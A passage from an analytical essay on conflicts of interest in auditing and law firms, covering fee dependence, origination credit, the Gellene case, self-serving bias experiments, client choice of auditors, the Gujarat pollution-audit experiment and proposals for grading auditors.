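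A partner can also depend on a client that pays very little, if a member of its audit committee also sits on the audit committees of other companies the partner audits. Partners who rely more on fees from those other companies issue fewer first-time going-concern reports and accept larger discretionary accruals, probably because they could lose several clients by upsetting one committee member. This dependence would not show up in studies that measure only the fee from the company under audit.

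A wide client base seems to help a partner act on doubts. The American Accounting Association describes evidence that highly sceptical partners are about 2.6 percentage points more likely to give a distressed company a going-concern report, in a sample where about 26 per cent of such companies received one. The difference was greater for partners with more clients. Chen and colleagues found that more profitable audit firms did better audits, and that the link was generally stronger for influential clients, where a lawsuit is a bigger danger. This fits the view that an auditor needs both something to lose and the means to survive losing a client.

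Dependence on a large, prominent client may therefore make auditors stricter on average, because they fear the consequences of a mistake. Dependence seems most dangerous when work is scarce or when one refusal puts several fees at risk. These studies offer little evidence about the case that worried Coffee, the rare partner with one enormous, apparently successful client.

### Who owns the client in a law firm

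Many law firms explicitly tie a partner's pay to particular clients through origination credit, which gives the partner who brought in a client a share of that client's fees, even if other lawyers do the work. If a client pays $5 million a year and the credit is 15 per cent, the originating partner receives $750,000. Lawyers use the term "eat what you kill" for a system in which partners earn roughly what they bring in. Under the traditional alternative, lockstep, pay rises with seniority and partners share good and bad years.

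Under origination credit, the partner who loses most from a refusal may not be the one who discovers the problem. A junior partner checking a prospectus might want to drop the client, but doing so would cost a senior colleague $750,000 a year, and that colleague may also influence the junior partner's pay and promotion.

The originating partner can also threaten to leave. American professional rules generally don't let law firms stop departing partners from competing with them, and clients are free to follow. If the client did, the firm would lose the whole $5 million, so its management has a reason to side with the partner. Audit partners usually have less power to take clients with them, because a multinational company needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries. Still, some of Andersen's clients followed their audit team to a new firm after Andersen collapsed. *An Analysis of Forced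 Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) found that companies whose shareholders had more reason to distrust management were more likely to choose a firm their old audit team had not joined.

### John Gellene and Milbank

The best-known study of these pressures is *Eat What You Kill*, by the law professor Milton Regan. It tells the story of John Gellene, a bankruptcy partner at the New York firm Milbank Tweed who went to prison over a false disclosure. Gellene worked directly under Larry Lederman, a prominent Wall Street lawyer. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Lederman asked him in 1994 to handle the bankruptcy of Bucyrus-Erie, a maker of mining equipment. Bucyrus was already Lederman's client when Lederman moved to Milbank.

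Before the bankruptcy, the investment fund South Street had put $35 million into Bucyrus in return for a claim on its manufacturing equipment. The claim gave the fund priority over Bucyrus's largest creditor, Jackson National Life, whose loan was unsecured. As Bucyrus's bankruptcy lawyer, Milbank might have to challenge that claim, but it also represented South Street and people connected with it, including the financier Mikael Salovaara.

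A bankrupt company's lawyers need the court's approval and must not represent an interest opposed to the company's. Gellene therefore had to disclose under oath all of his firm's connections with the people involved, as Ripple (1999) explained when ruling on his appeal. The case brief *U.S. v. Gellene* reports that his first declaration mentioned Milbank's work for Goldman Sachs, which owned 49 per cent of Bucyrus, and for Jackson, but left out South Street and Salovaara. After objections, the court ordered a fuller statement, and he left them out again. Another Milbank partner, Toni Lichstein, twice asked him about a possible conflict, and both times he told her there was no problem.

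The court awarded Milbank $1.8 million in fees and expenses. When Jackson later discovered the connection and demanded that the firm repay the money, Gellene lied to his partners about the deadline for a reply and altered a document to hide its date. A jury convicted him on three counts. He received a 15-month sentence and a $15,000 fine, and Milbank had to give up the $1.8 million. Sather (2006) called him the only lawyer to go to jail for an incomplete disclosure of this kind.

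Gellene's case shows how a partner can depend on a colleague, though it isn't acquiescence in the usual sense, because he did not help a client commit fraud. Full disclosure could have taken the case away from Milbank, and it would have made trouble for the powerful partner who had brought in Bucyrus and on whom Gellene relied for work. Regan also points to what he calls a tournament among partners, who keep competing after promotion, and to specialised teams, whose members can easily assume that someone else has dealt with a problem.

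Yet the money at stake is a poor explanation for Gellene's conduct. He earned more than $2.72 million over four years at Milbank and risked all his future income to protect one engagement. He also lied when no fee depended on it. He had claimed for years to be a member of the New York bar, though he never was, and he misled a Colorado court about his failure to produce documents. Regan argues that Gellene tended to lie to escape the consequences of his own negligence. But Regan rejects the idea that he was simply a rogue, because his personality was not very different from other lawyers' and may even have suited a competitive practice. Even if Regan is right, the case of a man who lied this often is weak evidence of how pay and competition affect ordinary partners.

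### Reviews, rotation and pay

Firms try to limit the damage by having someone without a stake in the client check the work. Fox recommends a central group of experienced professionals who have no close contact with clients and review difficult judgments before the firm signs. Andersen had such a group, but its influence declined in the firm's last years, and the Enron team appears to have been exempt from getting its approval in close cases. Lichstein's questions at Milbank failed because only the partner under suspicion answered them. A reviewer needs independent access to the evidence and the power to stop the work.

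Auditors can also fail to catch fraud when they know where to look. Fox recounts that Andersen's auditors at the telephone company WorldCom met to work out how managers might inflate profits, and correctly identified the method WorldCom was using. They never tested for it because they hoped to win more consulting work.

Partner rotation changes the incentive itself. US law now requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down from that role after five years. If the partner in the earlier calculation can count on an equally valuable client afterwards, he loses at most five years of this client's fees by refusing, and the break-even probability falls from 60 to 37 per cent. In his final year it is only 9 per cent. Rotation therefore has the least effect at the start of the partner's term, when he also knows the company least well.

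The most direct remedy is to stop paying partners according to their own clients' fees. If the firm in the opening example pooled its profits and divided them equally, losing the $6 million client would cost the partner 0.07 per cent of his income instead of 60 per cent, and his break-even probability would fall by the same proportion. Pooling only half of each partner's pay would reduce the loss to about 30 per cent. Reynolds and Francis note that the large audit firms already shared some profits firm-wide and screened out risky clients centrally. They attribute the strict treatment of important clients to the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but they can't separate the effect of that fear from that of these controls in their data.

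Fox suggests that many firms may have adopted pay based on billings without appreciating the risk to their reputations. But a firm that pools its profits has to pay its most successful partners less than they could earn at a competitor that doesn't. A corporate lawyer with a loyal client can often take that client to a firm that pays partners for the business they bring in, whereas an audit partner whose client needs a worldwide firm may have few other firms to take it to.

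## Unconscious bias towards the paying client

The partner who weighs 60 per cent of his income against the risk of exposure knows that the accounts are false. Some researchers think auditors seldom reach that point, because they persuade themselves that the client's figures are acceptable. Max Bazerman and two co-authors argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) that auditors very rarely collude with clients on purpose, and that even the most honest auditor cannot be impartial about a company that hires and pays the audit firm.

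One of their examples was Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain that overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. A jury found its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to investors for fraud. The investors said the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing for selling too few of its services. If he acted deliberately, he ignored warning signs to protect his career. On Bazerman's view, the same pressure could have affected which signs he noticed and how seriously he took them, without him deciding to ignore anything.

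### How an honest auditor might end up hiding a fraud

Self-serving bias is the tendency to interpret evidence in one's own favour while believing that one is being fair. Accounting offers many opportunities for it. If a company estimates that 95 per cent of its customers will pay their bills, an auditor who hopes to agree may ask only whether the evidence allows that figure. An auditor with no stake in the answer is more likely to ask whether 90 per cent fits the evidence better.

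*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that slant a professional's conclusions without the professional noticing. It describes how this might happen over four years, through what psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting two mistakes, and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, auditor and client are both hiding what they did.

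The sequence alone does not prove bias, because Corona and Randhawa's *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* derives much the same pattern from an auditor who calculates correctly every year. The two accounts differ mainly about the first years, when Moore and Tetlock's auditor sees nothing wrong.

Some of the people an auditor might hurt also seem more real to the auditor than others. Suppose the finance director would lose her job if the auditor refused to sign, and 100,000 shareholders would lose $50 each if the auditor signed false accounts. The shareholders would lose $5 million in total, but the auditor has lunch with the finance director and could not name a single shareholder. The finance director would also be angry at once, whereas a lawsuit might come years later or never.

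### What the experiments found

Loewenstein and colleagues gave volunteers the file from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and told each which side to represent. Before negotiating, the volunteers privately predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award. The plaintiffs' predictions were substantially higher than the defendants', even though a prediction could not influence the judge. The size of the gap strongly predicted whether a pair would fail to settle, which cost both sides money.

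The bias was hard to remove. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, neither paying volunteers for accuracy nor making them write an essay for the other side had a measurable effect. Teaching them about the bias convinced them that their opponents would suffer from it. But when volunteers read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap shrank substantially and almost every pair settled quickly. This suggests that people become biased while taking in the evidence and cannot easily undo it afterwards.

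*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest firms. Each read five short cases to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million, and it wanted to record the $212 million difference between the price and the team's net assets as an asset called goodwill. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

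A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The auditors' own figures for each case were also more favourable to the company when they worked for it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Since the cases had no agreed answers, we can't tell whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict. Still, the auditors had reasons to be wary of bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen.

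Two further experiments used members of the public. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's value and could earn $3 by coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, though their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

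Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their side's gains, and some the chance of more work from their client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. In the second experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and sellers' agents still gave higher values than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Whether the agents had met their clients made no significant difference. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and treatment, either experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But if the results are right, working for one side is enough to bias people, and paying them more to please it adds little.

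That would help reconcile the laboratory results with the studies of real audits, in which auditors were mostly at least as strict with clients who provided a larger share of their fees. If the bias grew with the fee, auditors should have been more lenient with those clients. But a bias that affects every auditor whom a client hires would not show up in a comparison of large and small clients, because small clients hire their auditors too.

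Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio studied more senior professionals, 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. According to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, the auditors read a case containing errors and difficult judgments, then decided how much to change the figures of a client that was discussing a merger. In one version, the client's managers only asked the auditor to consider the changes in light of the talks. In another, they asked the auditor to waive any more changes and said that keeping the audit depended on the merger.

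Auditors proposed smaller changes when they identified more with the client, and also when they were explicitly pressured. But they proposed larger changes when they felt the pressure was so intense that it threatened their view of themselves as independent professionals. A reanalysis of a 2003 experiment with American auditors found similar resistance. These results fit the idea that influence works best when the auditor doesn't notice it. Salterio said he had never met an auditor who wanted a bribe, but had met many "who really identify with client management".

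Koch and Salterio measured how much each auditor identified with the client rather than varying it, so the link between identification and leniency is weaker evidence than the effect of pressure. Auditors who are lenient by temperament may also be the ones who get on well with clients.

### Do the results apply to real audits?

The experiments offered a prize of $3, and no participant risked a career or a lawsuit. Moore and colleagues accept that the absence of any threat of punishment is probably the most serious limit on their results. They reply that real auditors face stronger pressures in both directions, which would cancel out only by a remarkable coincidence. The pressure to please the client is immediate, while punishment is distant and uncertain. Even so, the experiments tested one person's reading of a short case, whereas an audit team spends months on the evidence and a second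 partner may review its work. An individual's bias could disappear before the firm signs, or it could grow as colleagues reinforce one another.

Training might also teach professionals to resist the bias. The experiment with 139 auditors counts against this, since neither age nor experience affected the results. But its auditors were 29 years old on average and had worked in auditing for an average of five years, so few had decades of practice. The German study is better evidence on this point, because its auditors were senior enough to sign opinions and still responded to the client's wishes.

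It is harder to tell whether an auditor sincerely agrees with a client or only pretends to. Either auditor would sign the same report, be more likely to approve doubtful figures when the rules are vague, and deny being influenced by money. The private estimates are the best evidence for sincerity, because the agents lost money by being wrong and had nothing to gain from their clients. They show that sincere bias can occur, but not what share of real audit failures it causes.

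### The "irrational auditor" in court

Other courts took up Judge Easterbrook's argument in DiLeo that an accountant would be irrational to join a client's fraud. The Journal of Accountancy (1998) reports one example, a suit by investors over the accounts of a company called Cygne. The investors had to plead scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud requires. Judge Kram rejected their claim against the auditor partly because it would have been "economically irrational" for the firm to condone a fraud for its usual fee and risk its reputation and licence.

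Robert Prentice, a professor at the University of Texas business school, used the psychological research to argue against this reasoning. *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability* (Pritchard, 2005) summarises his argument that auditors are likely to take risks with their firm's reputation that look irrational from outside, so a court should not assume that they didn't. The article *Enron* extends the courts' logic: if people always acted rationally, Enron's managers could not have committed a fraud that ruined their company and exposed them to long prison sentences.

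This is a good answer to Easterbrook's premise, but it doesn't necessarily help investors win. An auditor who honestly believed the accounts were accurate did not intend to deceive, and the main federal anti-fraud rule does not cover negligence. Investors can still succeed in the lower courts by proving recklessness, for instance by showing that the auditor ignored obvious warnings. But Donelson and Prentice (2012), in *Scienter Pleading and Rule 10b-5*, found that courts often apply a stricter test of recklessness to auditors than to other defendants. Some courts require conduct close to an intent to help the fraud. Donelson and Prentice found no basis in the statute for the stricter test, and thought the law so vague that judges' unconscious biases could decide cases.

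Pritchard accepts much of the psychology but draws the opposite conclusion. If auditors cannot realistically overcome the bias, huge damages will not make them more accurate, and shareholders will pay for the damages through higher audit fees. He would make auditors liable for securities fraud only if they knew the accounts were false. His argument is strongest for individual auditors. A firm can be aware of a bias that its partners cannot see in themselves, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to have someone else check their work.

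### Lawyers who miss a client's fraud

In *Where Were the Lawyers?* (1993), Donald Langevoort, a law professor who had worked at the SEC, applied similar research to lawyers. He asked why prominent lawyers seemed to have been involved in so many financial frauds. He warned that nobody knew how often lawyers were complicit, or how often they had quietly stopped a client from breaking the law.

In *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?*, Langevoort (2019) recalls that the case that puzzled him most was that of Clark Clifford, a revered Washington lawyer charged with knowingly helping a foreign bank violate disclosure rules. Clifford said that anyone hearing the facts would think him either corrupt or stupid. Langevoort looked for a third explanation, which was that a lawyer can be too close to a client to see risks that would be plain from a distance.

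Lawyers may be especially prone to this bias. Their duty of loyalty gives them a respectable reason to take the client's side, and vague laws let them do so without feeling that they have done anything wrong. Langevoort also cites research showing that people cheat more readily to benefit someone else than themselves. Each small favour then becomes the standard for judging the next. He supports this with a study by Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman, which found that companies in trouble with the SEC had typically begun with aggressive but defensible accounting and only gradually moved into misreporting. But that study is about managers and does not show what their lawyers noticed.

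Langevoort is unsure that his explanation is the usual one. British researchers Steven Vaughan and Emma Oakley interviewed lawyers at elite London firms, and many said openly that ethics had little place in their work beyond obeying the law. Lawyers this candid do not seem to be deceiving themselves. Langevoort suggests that unconscious compromises early in a career may wear down a lawyer's conscience until later ones are deliberate. If so, the psychological account could apply to a lawyer early in a career, and the incentive account later.

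### Why the remedies differ

Suppose keeping a client is worth $500,000 to a partner, and approving false accounts would cost him $5 million if anyone found out. An impartial colleague would estimate a 20 per cent chance that the accounts are false and will be exposed. The expected penalty is $1 million, so the partner should refuse. But if bias leads him to estimate the chance at 2 per cent, he expects to lose only $100,000 and signs. The penalty would have to exceed $25 million to change his mind, and if he sees no risk at all, no penalty would deter him.

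In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein therefore told the SEC to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than pursue better training or stronger sanctions. Dismissing sanctions goes too far if some auditors deliberately weigh the gains and risks of misreporting, since penalties still deter them. Eliminating the conflicts is also hard. In the valuation experiments, agents on a fixed fee remained biased, so stopping auditors from selling other services to their clients would probably not be enough while the client still hired them.

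Telling investors about a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but disclosure has "many shortcomings", according to Cain's dissertation, which Moore and Loewenstein supervised. It can even make advice worse. Suppose an adviser believes a company is worth $10 million but tells the buyer $11 million because he earns a commission on the sale. If he has to disclose the commission, he may say $13 million instead, because he expects the buyer to discount his figure or feels that the buyer has had fair warning. A buyer who takes off $1 million is left with an estimate of $12 million, which is further from the truth than the original $11 million. Investors already know that companies pay their auditors, but few could say how much to adjust a company's profits as a result.

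A more promising approach is to change who judges the evidence and what they know when they judge it. Moore and colleagues recommend making auditors answer to respected experts inside the firm whose views they can't easily guess, since people who know what their audience wants tend to find reasons for it. The lawsuit experiments suggest that a reviewer should also study the evidence before learning which side wants which answer. Asking auditors for their own figure before showing them the client's may not help. In the experiment with 139 auditors, there was no significant difference between the two orders, but those auditors knew from the start who had hired them.

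## The client's choice of its own auditor

A company both pays its auditor and chooses it, and the choice matters more. A fee alone gives the client little influence. For example, a restaurant may have to pay for its hygiene inspection, but if it cannot pick the inspector, the inspector gains nothing by passing a dirty kitchen unless the restaurant offers a bribe. Letting companies choose their auditors can lead to lenient audits even when every auditor is honest and resists pressure from clients.

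Suppose a company wants to report a profit of $60 million, and its four possible auditors sincerely disagree about how to account for a difficult contract. They would approve profits of up to $48 million, $50 million, $52 million and $58 million. An auditor picked at random would allow $52 million on average. A company that can guess the auditors' views will hire the most generous one and report $58 million. This can happen without anyone lying or worrying about losing a fee. But if other companies choose the same way, the strictest auditor will keep losing clients until it relaxes its views or leaves the business.

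### The deferential audit

In 2019 Coffee attributed audit failure mainly to the client's choice of its own auditor. He argued that managers may want a quick, deferential audit that raises few problems, and that investors cannot tell a superior audit from a mediocre one. A firm therefore gains nothing by paying for more careful work, and auditing becomes a "commodity" business in which firms compete by accommodating the client and keeping their costs down.

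After Enron, he had blamed changes in the 1990s that made acquiescing to clients more profitable and less risky, and reformers could hope to reverse those changes. In his later account, an auditor can fail investors every year just by giving the client what it wants, even without a boom, consulting work or fraud.

The two accounts also differ on whether more competition would help. If the problem is that four firms face too little competition, regulators should encourage new ones. If managers are looking for auditors who will defer to them, new firms may compete by being more deferential. Coffee points to the credit-rating agencies, which inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis because they feared losing business to one another.

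He offered this as a possibility and called himself agnostic about the rival explanations. The evidence is mixed. Audit committees rate audits more highly than inspectors do, which fits the claim that outsiders cannot judge quality. But companies tend to pay more for a well-known firm and to prefer one with better inspection results, and managers who wanted only deference would have little reason to do either.

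### What it costs to dismiss an auditor

A US public company cannot replace an auditor that disagrees with it without disclosing the change. Within four business days, it must report in a public filing that the auditor resigned or was dismissed. The filing must describe any serious disagreement about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years, even if it was resolved. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must publish the letter. If the company consulted the new auditor about the disputed matter before hiring it, the company must disclose that too.

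These rules protect a strict auditor, since investors may read its dismissal as a warning. They help much less when the auditor is timid, because an auditor who approves a figure for fear of losing the client leaves no disagreement to disclose. A company can also pressure its auditor without any filing by cutting the consulting work it buys from the firm. Investors' suspicion of dismissals may also discourage a company from replacing a bad auditor.

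### Audit committees and rotation

Although the audit committee now formally appoints the auditor at listed US companies, Coffee starts from the premise that management chooses. Committee members are part-time, while managers work with the auditors and can say which firm was easy to deal with. Britain's competition authority found that two-thirds of chief financial officers at large companies had once worked for one of the four largest audit firms, so many know the firms from the inside, and an auditor may hope to join a client's management one day.

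The United States requires only the lead audit partner to rotate. European Union law goes further and makes listed companies change audit firms, normally after ten years. Changing the whole firm has much the same advantages as changing the partner.

But compulsory rotation also gives management another chance to choose. Suppose the company in the opening example had started with the firm that would allow a profit of only $48 million. Dismissing that firm would normally raise questions, but under compulsory rotation the company can move to the firm that would allow $58 million and say that the law required the change. Coffee therefore thinks that who picks the replacement matters more than how often the auditor changes.

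A company may have few auditors to choose from. A global bank may find only one or two firms large and specialised enough to audit it, and one of them may prefer to keep selling it advice rather than audit it. Between 2013 and late 2018, 41 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index changed auditor, and all of them hired one of the four largest firms.

### Taking the choice away in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when clients lose this choice comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

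The system already had safeguards that reformers often recommend for company audits. No audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its licence. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

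The experiment covered 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system.

| | Ordinary system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, unannounced |
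| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. Auditors in the ordinary system had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

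The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the scheme. The readings at plants in the unreformed system also look more like deliberate invention than the unconscious bias Bazerman described, because a biased auditor might shade a measurement but would be unlikely to place so many plants just inside the limit.

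Plants responded to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator behaved. Over 70 per cent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's power, compared with under 10 per cent for readings just above the limit.

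The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Auditors may have been more honest because they feared the repeat measurements, or because the higher fee gave them more to lose. Two findings suggest that removing the plants' choice was only part of the explanation. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had their measurements checked also became more accurate even at ordinary plants, which still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, so both findings are tentative.

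The parts of the package may also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. Randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to do the work if the researchers had left the fee at 24,000 rupees.

Company accounts are harder to check than factory emissions because two honest accountants may disagree about the value of a contract, while an engineer can repeat an emissions measurement ten days later and compare the results. A financial auditor also spends a long time learning a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that any assignment should last longer than a year. In pollution control, at least, random assignment has continued beyond the experiment. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require it.

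### How much should an auditor reveal?

Even an auditor whom the client cannot dismiss has to decide how much to reveal about what it will accept. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2026) models this as a negotiation. Only the auditor knows the right value for an asset, and the manager wants to report the highest value the auditor will approve. If the auditor reveals exactly what the right value is, the manager can work out how far above it he can go.

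In the paper's example, the right value is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9, which we can take as millions of dollars. The auditor accepts any report within $1 million of the right value. Her loss is the square of the error if she accepts the report, and 1 if she rejects it. Whatever she says must be true, though it can be vague.

| What the auditor tells the manager | What the manager reports | Auditor's average loss |
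|---|---|---|
| The exact value | $1 million too much | 1.00 |
| Nothing | $8 million | 0.83 |
| Whether it is in the range 1–2, 2–5 or 5–9 | $2 million, $4 million or $8 million | 0.58 |
| Which of five equal ranges it is in | $1 million above the bottom of the range | 0.25 |

If the auditor says nothing, the manager gambles by reporting $8 million, which she has to reject whenever the right value is below $7 million. Suppose she instead divides the possible values into five equal ranges and tells him which one contains the right value, for example $1 million to $2.6 million. He then reports $2 million, which she will accept wherever in that range the value lies. If he reported $2.3 million, she would reject it if the value were below $1.3 million, a chance of about 19 per cent. A rejected report is worth nothing to him, so reporting $2.3 million would be worth only about $1.87 million on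 average, and he prefers to report $2 million.

More than 99 per cent of US public companies receive an unqualified opinion. In the model, an auditor who guides the client skilfully never has to refuse one, which may explain part of this figure. The rarity of refusals therefore does not prove that auditors are lenient.

The model also shows why the auditor's fear of losing the client matters. Suppose it makes her tolerate errors of up to $2 million instead of $1 million. By the paper's formula, her best policy is then to use three equal ranges. This vagueness helps her, but the average overstatement still rises from $0.2 million to about $0.67 million.

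However, a more independent auditor may give the manager less guidance overall. Because she tolerates less error, she has to be more precise when the right value is low, which is when the manager is most tempted to gamble, but she can sometimes be vaguer when it is high.

Matsuno leaves out the client's choice of auditor, and adding it would probably make it harder for an auditor to stay vague. A company looking for a new auditor can ask several firms how they would treat a transaction, and a firm that gives a vague answer may lose the work. A finance director who used to work for the audit firm may already know its limits. Managers can also choose the transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a manager chooses a deal worth 42 on average over one worth 48, because he can expect to report 51.5 for the worse deal and only 50 for the better one.

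### Grading auditors and letting shareholders replace them

Coffee proposes a remedy for each half of his diagnosis. To help investors tell good audits from bad, the regulator would grade auditors from excellent to failing, on a compulsory curve so that they could not all get top marks. If an auditor's work for a client stayed poor for perhaps three years, the regulator would publish the grades for that client. Further low grades could force the client to change auditor, cost the audit firm part of its fee or bar it from taking new clients. To weaken management's control over the choice of auditor, Coffee would let shareholders who together own 10 per cent of a company propose a different one, and all the shareholders would vote.

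Publishing auditor grades and letting shareholders propose a replacement auditor would not work well separately. If managers still controlled the choice, a manager who wanted a deferential audit could use the grades to find one. Without the grades, shareholders would have little idea whom to propose.

Shareholders may not use the power even if they have it, because whoever proposes a new auditor pays for the campaign while all shareholders share the benefit. Coffee expects activist hedge funds, which buy stakes in struggling companies and campaign for board seats, to make use of a bad grade. He also thinks large asset managers could cheaply form a view of the few big audit firms and apply it to every company they own. There is some precedent for shareholders rejecting an auditor. In May 2018 shareholders in SIG, a British building-products company whose accounts had come into question, refused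 to reappoint Deloitte.

The asset managers seem more promising allies than the hedge funds. A hedge fund that hopes to sell its shares at a profit within a year or two has little reason to want an auditor who will reduce the company's reported earnings. It is more likely to attack the auditor after a scandal, when the shares have already fallen. Coffee's own example is a company that has just had to correct its accounts. Finding a replacement would also be difficult. Coffee doubts that one of the four largest firms would challenge another, since its rivals could retaliate by challenging it at its own clients. Smaller firms might be willing, but few could audit a multinational company.

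The grades would also have to be reliable. Suppose inspectors review 60 audits at each of two firms and find serious problems in 12 at one and 18 at the other. If the firms' work were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four. A compulsory curve would nonetheless push the two firms towards different grades. Grades for a single client would rest on even less evidence.

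The deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 per cent at the four largest firms. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. Firms appear to think others care about these results. *EY reports improved audit quality* (Cohn, 2026) describes Ernst & Young's 2026 audit quality report, which showed the firm's biggest improvement ever in inspection findings. Such reporting is mildly encouraging for a plan that relies on public grades, although a firm has less reason to advertise a bad year.

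Falling rates can also mean that inspectors have become more lenient, and a grading scheme needs a regulator willing to give bad grades. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a proposal to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, but it did not become law. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, now plans to overhaul the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), so future rates may not be comparable with past ones.

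In 2018, a review commissioned by the British government recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, with a stronger body whose powers would be set out in legislation. Parliament had still not created that body by the end of 2025. Coffee doubted that British regulators would grade harshly even if the law required it, because he thought the country's "old boys club" preferred gentle, private reprimands.

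## Selling consulting services to audit clients

Audit firms also sell tax advice, computer systems and management consulting. Cross-selling means using one engagement, such as an audit, to sell the same client other services. Audits make this easier because the staff spend months inside the company, see where its systems are weak and meet the managers who buy consulting. The company can then influence the firm by deciding how much other work to give it, even when dismissing it as auditor would be awkward.

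### How consulting grew

In 1990 consulting brought in 12 per cent of the fees that the largest US audit firms earned from SEC-registered audit clients, and auditing brought in 71 per cent. By 1999 consulting had risen to 32 per cent and auditing had fallen to 48 per cent. Tax work made up the rest in both years. Across all the firms' clients, including those they did not audit, consulting had overtaken auditing, with 44 per cent of fees against 34 per cent.

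The largest companies bought a lot of consulting from their auditors. According to Knowledge at Wharton, SEC staff examined fee disclosures from more than half of the Fortune 1000, a list of the biggest US companies, and found that for every dollar these companies paid for an audit, they paid the same firm an average of $2.69 for other services. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee cited a survey in which large Chicago companies paid their auditors about three times as much for consulting as for auditing.

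In 1999, 75 per cent of the SEC audit clients of the five largest firms bought no consulting from their auditor, and only 4 per cent paid more for consulting than for the audit. But some very large audit failures happened at companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditor. Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed Waste Management about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work. Until 1997, every chief financial officer of Waste Management had previously worked for Andersen.

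### Pressure that investors cannot see

Coffee thought this growth gave managers a new way to control their auditors, just as lawsuits were becoming less of a threat. He argued that a firm may sell the audit cheaply, even at a loss, to win a client that will buy consulting. Unlike DeAngelo's low-balling auditor, which recovers its losses from later audit fees, such a firm recovers them from other services, so it makes money on the client only while management keeps buying them.

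Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year to carry out and the firm charges $1.8 million. It also sells the client $4 million of consulting a year, a quarter of which is profit. The firm loses $200,000 on the audit, earns $1 million on the consulting and makes $800,000 overall.

Suppose the auditor objects to $20 million of the client's revenue. The finance director could threaten to dismiss the firm, but the company would have to disclose the dismissal and any serious disagreement behind it. If the company is worth $2 billion and its shares fall by 3 per cent on the news, shareholders lose $60 million, so the auditor can guess that the finance director won't risk dismissing the firm.

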